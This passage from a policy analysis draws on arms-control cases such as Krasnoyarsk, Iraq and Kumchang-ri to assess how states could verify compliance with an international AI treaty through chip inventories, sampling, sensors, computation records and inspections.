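*Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology* (Pabian, 2015) describes a building site near Shiraz, Iran, that could have caused a false alarm, though the report doesn't mention anyone raising one. A satellite image from June 2009 shows a large round concrete foundation, much like that of a reactor at Arak a few years earlier. Iran had also declared that it would build a research reactor at Shiraz, so an analyst might have expected one there.

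The foundation belonged to a 30-story cylindrical hotel beside a shopping mall. Websites about the project and photographs posted online would have quickly shown this. Older images showed that the site had been an amusement park in 2005. Someone who relied only on new satellite images would have had to wait for the hotel to go up.

Press reports alleged that a factory in northeastern Syria might be a secret uranium enrichment plant. Researchers compared internet photographs with a 3D model of the buildings, and a German journalist interviewed the chief engineer who had built them. Pabian concludes that the factory was a cotton-spinning plant. In both cases, the useful evidence came from people who knew the building for ordinary reasons. Far fewer such people would know a secret data center on a military base.

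The consequences were much more serious in Iraq. In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell showed the United Nations Security Council satellite images of a munitions depot. Analysts had identified trucks there as chemical decontamination vehicles, and Powell argued that Iraq was removing banned weapons before inspectors arrived. Nine days later, Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, replied in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003* (Blix, 2003) that the two images were taken several weeks apart and that the movement of munitions could just as easily have been routine. Iraq had also declared the depot, so it would have expected an inspection.

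Blix's explanation was plausible, but it didn't prove that the trucks were harmless. Only the search after the American-led invasion settled the larger question of whether Iraq was still stockpiling or making chemical weapons. It found no substantial stockpiles and no credible signs that Iraq had resumed production after 1991, according to the WMD Commission, which investigated the intelligence failure for the US president. The searchers published their main findings in autumn 2004, about 20 months after Powell's presentation.

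The commission found that analysts had relied too heavily on one type of truck as a sign of chemical weapons. It also found, in a passage quoted by OnTheIssues, that the apparent increase in activity at suspect sites may have come from taking more pictures. If trucks stand outside a depot one day in ten, five images a month would show them about once every two months, and 20 images a month would show them about twice a month, even if nothing at the depot had changed. The same could happen at a data center once it comes under suspicion, because analysts will order more images of it and see more deliveries.

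### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In July 1983, an American satellite detected a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to build new missile-warning radars only along their borders, facing outward, and this one was deep inside the country. The Soviet Union said it was for tracking satellites. The United States suspected it would guide interceptors in a nationwide missile defense, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*.

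In 1987 the Soviet Union let three US congressmen and their advisers visit the radar site for four hours. They took about 1,000 photographs and brought back concrete samples. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987) reports that they found a shoddy building, at least two years from completion, with no protection against a nuclear blast. They thought the radar would probably never be usable for missile defense and did not yet violate the ABM treaty. The Reagan administration replied that the radar did violate the treaty and that the Soviet Union had to dismantle it.

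In an internal note from December 1986, published by George Washington University, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev wrote that the building contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced into the country. The Soviet foreign minister publicly called it "a clear violation" on October 23, 1989, more than six years after the building was discovered. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reported evidence of dismantling by the following May.

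The visitors were right about the radar's purpose. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, identifies it as one of a series of early-warning radars that the Soviet government approved in 1979. It was meant to cover a gap in the northeast. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), the Soviet leadership chose a site that wasn't permitted mainly to save money. Building at a permitted site in the far north would have meant working in harsh weather without roads or other infrastructure.

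The administration was therefore right that the radar violated the treaty, though it was wrong about the radar's purpose. The violation could be established because the treaty regulated the radar's location and direction, which were visible in satellite images. If the treaty had banned only radars intended for missile defense, the Soviet Union could have defended its explanation for much longer, and the congressmen's visit would have supported that explanation.

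### Famous cases don't give an error rate

Four of these suspicions were false and one was true, but that doesn't mean four fifths of alarms are false. People remember these cases because they caused a crisis or made good stories, and the hotel is in the literature because it neatly illustrates a possible mistake.

Many suspicions are resolved without publicity. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, had a permanent commission for raising complaints about each other's compliance in private. The Carter administration said in 1979 that each Soviet activity it had raised there had either stopped or, after further information, turned out not to be a concern. But Richard Perle, a senior Pentagon official under Reagan, argued that Carter had resolved the complaints by accepting the violations. People using the same records could therefore disagree about how many of the complaints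 were false alarms.

The record also leaves out violations that nobody found. Syria began building a suspected reactor in about 2001 and disguised it with a false exterior that resembled the old fortresses nearby. It is in the record only because someone eventually discovered it. The cases can show how people went wrong and what helped them find out, but an error rate for data centers has to come from tests on data centers.

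### Tools for settling a suspicion about AI

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 report, describes six largely independent ways, which it calls layers, for states to check compliance with an AI agreement. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. The report includes satellite images only as a supplement.

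In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from more pessimistic assumptions, including that training works well when spread over many small data centers. They judge that states cannot yet verify rules on data center computing but could after five years of serious effort. They think checks made without the other state's cooperation are of limited use because they reveal the broad shape of its investments but not what it computes.

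The reports agree, but they are only partly independent, since Miles Brundage is an author of both. Aaron Scher, the lead author of the draft treaty, also contributed to the second report. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers only the use of thousands of chips for several months, so its optimistic conclusions may not hold for limits as low as the draft treaty's. At half their peak 8-bit speed, 5,000 H100s could perform almost 4 × 10^25 operations in three months, nearly 40 times the draft's upper limit for a training run.

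The table compares the main tools.

| Tool | What it could settle | What it could expose | Available in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of sites and chips | Whether a site is allowed, its capacity, whether it holds AI chips | Locations, owners, chip numbers | Companies have records, but no treaty requires them to share these |
| Consultation | Anything the state can explain convincingly | Only what the state decides to show | Yes, if governments agree to talk |
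| Design check | How much computing a building can hold | Floor plans, power and cooling | The skills exist, but inspectors have no right of entry |
| Cameras and seals | Whether declared chips stay in place | Movements of staff and equipment | The equipment exists, but no AI agreement uses it |
| Visit to a suspect site | Capacity, the presence of AI chips, whether they are running that day | Hardware and layout, perhaps customers | Possible, but only by invitation |
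| Power sensors | Whether chips are running and probably whether they are training | The rhythm and size of workloads | Tested on single chips and small servers |
| Network monitoring | Whether the traffic between chips fits the declared job | Data passing between chips, unless the device keeps it confidential | Needs more development |
| Records of computation | Whether a job is training and whether it is prohibited | Code, data and models, unless the check is confidential | Parts exist, but not a version that is secure against a state |

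### How a declaration changes what a building means

A newly discovered building full of busy AI chips violates a declaration rule like the draft treaty's, whatever the chips are computing. Under a simple ban on training, the building is not evidence of a violation, because the chips could be running models for users.

The inspections in Iraq show how much easier such rules are to apply. Blix told the Security Council that Iraq had imported 380 missile engines outside the required procedure, which was a violation whatever Iraq meant to do with them. Iraq had also rebuilt chambers for casting rocket motors, which remained prohibited because they could produce motors for missiles with ranges well beyond the 150-kilometer limit. A nearly finished test stand for powerful engines was harder to judge because whether it was allowed depended on its use, and inspectors had not linked it to any prohibited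 activity. Like the imported engines, an undeclared AI cluster would be a violation regardless of its purpose, whereas a declared data center under a training ban would, like the test stand, have to be judged by its use.

Under a declaration rule, the main remaining doubt about an unlisted site is whether it holds AI chips. It might instead be a bitcoin mine, a supercomputer without AI chips or an ordinary data center. A treaty could reduce this doubt by making states list large sites of those kinds too, giving only each site's location and general purpose. If every computing site above 50 megawatts had to be listed, any unlisted site of that size would need an explanation. But the list would also have to include classified government data centers, and it would not cover the small clusters that are hardest to find.

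Honest mistakes would be common if the limit were low. If the world had 10,000 clusters just above the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, and law-abiding owners forgot to declare 1 percent of them, inspectors would eventually find 100 unintentional violations, perhaps at universities that had bought a third server. Each would be a real breach, but it would be absurd to treat it like a hidden site with 10,000 chips.

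Consultation is the obvious way to resolve these suspicions. A state that is asked privately can add a forgotten cluster to the list or explain what a building is for, without a public accusation. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 might carry such questions, although the governments did not create it for checking compliance. Talks can deal with ambiguity, but a state that is deliberately cheating can use them to gain time, as Perle complained about the Soviet-American commission.

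### Counting chips and checking buildings

A list is useful only if inspectors can check it. They don't need to examine every chip, because they can choose serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. If the owner has secretly removed a share *f* of the chips and the inspectors check *n*, then, as long as *n* is a small part of the total:

chance of finding at least one missing = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

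Suppose a site declares 105,000 chips, about the number of Ascend 910Cs that Epoch AI attributes to Horinger, and the owner has moved 1 percent of them elsewhere. Inspectors who checked 300 chips would have a 95 percent chance of noticing that some were missing. But the missing 1,050 chips would have about as much computing power as 800 H100s, which could reach the draft treaty's upper limit in about 15 days. Inspectors would have to check about 14,000 chips to have the same chance of noticing that 21 were gone, roughly the number the draft allows outside declared sites.

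An inventory would remove much of the guesswork in the Horinger estimate. Outsiders had to assume which chips Huawei used and how full the racks were, and their 90 percent range ran from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. An inspector with an inventory list could learn both in an afternoon at the site. Remote checks of chip locations, like Nvidia's, could supplement the count between visits.

Old stocks are harder to account for. In Iraq, a document suggested that about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were "unaccounted for". Blix warned against concluding that the chemicals existed, but he couldn't rule it out. Iraq said it had destroyed its chemical weapons material in 1991, without inspectors present. Twelve years later it offered a list of 83 participants who could be interviewed. Inspectors had little hope of measuring materials that Iraqis had poured into the ground years earlier. A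 state that scrapped old AI chips without witnesses would create the same problem, so inspectors should watch the destruction or at least record the chips' serial numbers.

Design checks would establish what a building can hold. The Americans at Kumchang-ri did something similar when they measured the tunnels and found them unsuitable for a reactor. At a data center, inspectors would compare the drawings with the installed transformers, cooling pipes, racks and network cables, preferably before the operator installed the chips, when there are few secrets to see. A hall without fast connections between its racks would be poorly suited to a large training run, though the owner could add them later.

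Inspectors can observe a site directly only while they are there, so they use cameras and seals to monitor it between visits. In Iraq, UN inspectors put seals and tags on equipment and checked tags that earlier teams had left. An intact seal on a rack of AI chips would suggest that nobody had removed or replaced hardware since the last visit, but it would not show what program the chips were running.

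### Checking what the chips computed

Power sensors inside the fence are the first of these tools that could help distinguish training from serving users, but their accuracy on real sites is still unknown. A device on the network cables could compare the traffic between chips with the job the operator declared. In a large training run, the chips exchange results at every step, while chips that serve separate users have less reason to do so across a whole hall. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that operators could retrofit some versions of this device to existing chips, but that the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware near the chips.

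Records of computation would provide the most direct evidence, because they could show both what kind of job a site ran and how large it was. In outline, a check could work like this:

1. During training, the operator saves the program, the data and regular checkpoints of the model. It gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file.
2. Inspectors choose some stretches between checkpoints at random. Computers that both sides trust repeat those stretches from the saved files.
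3. If the repeated calculation ends at the next saved checkpoint, that part of the record is probably genuine.
4. Inspectors add up the computation in all declared jobs and compare it with the amount that the sensors suggest the site performed.

The third step catches false records and the fourth catches missing ones. If 5 percent of the stretches were false and each false one failed when repeated, the same sampling formula gives a 95 percent chance of exposing the fraud by checking 60. For a run with 10,000 stretches, that would mean repeating 0.6 percent of the work.

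Fingerprints, unlike power readings, could also reveal that an operator has divided one prohibited run into many jobs, each too small to report. If one job's starting model has the same fingerprint as the previous job's final model, inspectors can see that the jobs belong together and add up their operations. The operator could disguise the link by changing the model slightly between jobs, so inspectors would also have to ask where every starting model came from.

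This method isn't ready to use against a determined state. Repeated calculations can differ slightly because of rounding, so inspectors have to allow some tolerance, which a cheater may exploit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists detecting programs and data designed to fool a partial rerun as an unsolved problem. The comparison in the fourth step is also imprecise. In the energy calculations by Kimpson and colleagues, a site could hide up to 5.9 percent of its computing capacity even under the strictest checks.

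Chips could record their own use, which would give the clearest view of what they are doing. Some of the necessary security features are already common because cloud customers want them too. But the inspecting state would have to trust that the manufacturer had not built in a backdoor, and chips without secure features might need to be replaced.

People are the most readily available source of evidence, because whistleblower programs and interviews need no new technology. An engineer who worked on a secret run could settle in an hour a suspicion that years of images had left unresolved. How well these methods work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. In Iraq, many people refused to speak to inspectors without an official or a tape recorder in the room, and only three had accepted private interviews by mid-February 2003.

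Informants can also be wrong or dishonest. An Iranian opposition group alleged that a site in Tehran was an underground enrichment plant. Pabian describes how the researcher Jeffrey Lewis found the GPS track of a European technician who had visited the site, emailed the technician, and made a strong case that the site processed security badges. A blogger showed that the group's photograph of the alleged plant was part of a company brochure picture taken above ground.

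### Secrets and refusals

A visit to a data center could expose valuable secrets. The servers hold models that were expensive to train, the operator's code and customers' data, and some may do military work. The Soviet Union denounced the most intrusive inspections as espionage, and a state that thinks it is ahead in AI would have good reason to fear espionage too.

One way to protect the models at a site is to limit what inspectors may do. At Kumchang-ri, the United States and North Korea agreed beforehand that the team could measure and film all the underground areas of the main complex but photograph only certain buildings above ground. Inspectors at a data center could likewise count chips and read serial numbers without connecting anything to the servers. This would protect the models fairly well but would settle only questions about hardware.

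For questions about computation, Harack and colleagues propose a data center whose hardware and software both sides have verified. An operator's records would go there for checking. The idea is promising because the rival state would learn whether the records passed without seeing them. But both states would have to trust every important chip and program in that building, and the data centers under inspection would need special devices. Harack and colleagues think this could work within a few years, but nobody has shown that it would withstand an attack by a major intelligence service.

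States can also refuse a visit, but refusal alone is weak evidence of guilt. North Korea refused for months to allow a visit to tunnels that turned out to be empty. In the earlier example with 1,000 sites and two breaches, an alarm raised the probability of a breach to 3.5 percent. If 90 percent of guilty states and 30 percent of innocent ones would refuse, a refusal triples the odds and raises the probability to about 10 percent. That is still too low for a public accusation if accusing an innocent state is as bad as failing to accuse a guilty one.

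*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that a treaty could make refusing an inspection a breach in itself, so that inspectors would not have to guess why a state refused. The report adds that states could also presume that a refusal indicates a substantive violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. The first rule seems safer, because an innocent state may refuse in order to protect a military secret. The Kumchang-ri agreement is a poor precedent, since North Korea received food worth about $300 million after opening an empty tunnel to inspectors, and other states might conclude that they could profit from suspicious construction.

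Inspectors can work quickly where a state has accepted visits. By mid-February 2003, a UN team of about 100 inspectors had carried out more than 400 inspections in Iraq in 11 weeks, all without notice. At that rate, they could have visited all 52 sites that set off an alarm in the example within two weeks. But Iraq admitted the inspectors under Security Council orders and the threat of invasion. The United States and China would be negotiating as equals, and each would have to open its own data centers on the same terms it demanded from the other.
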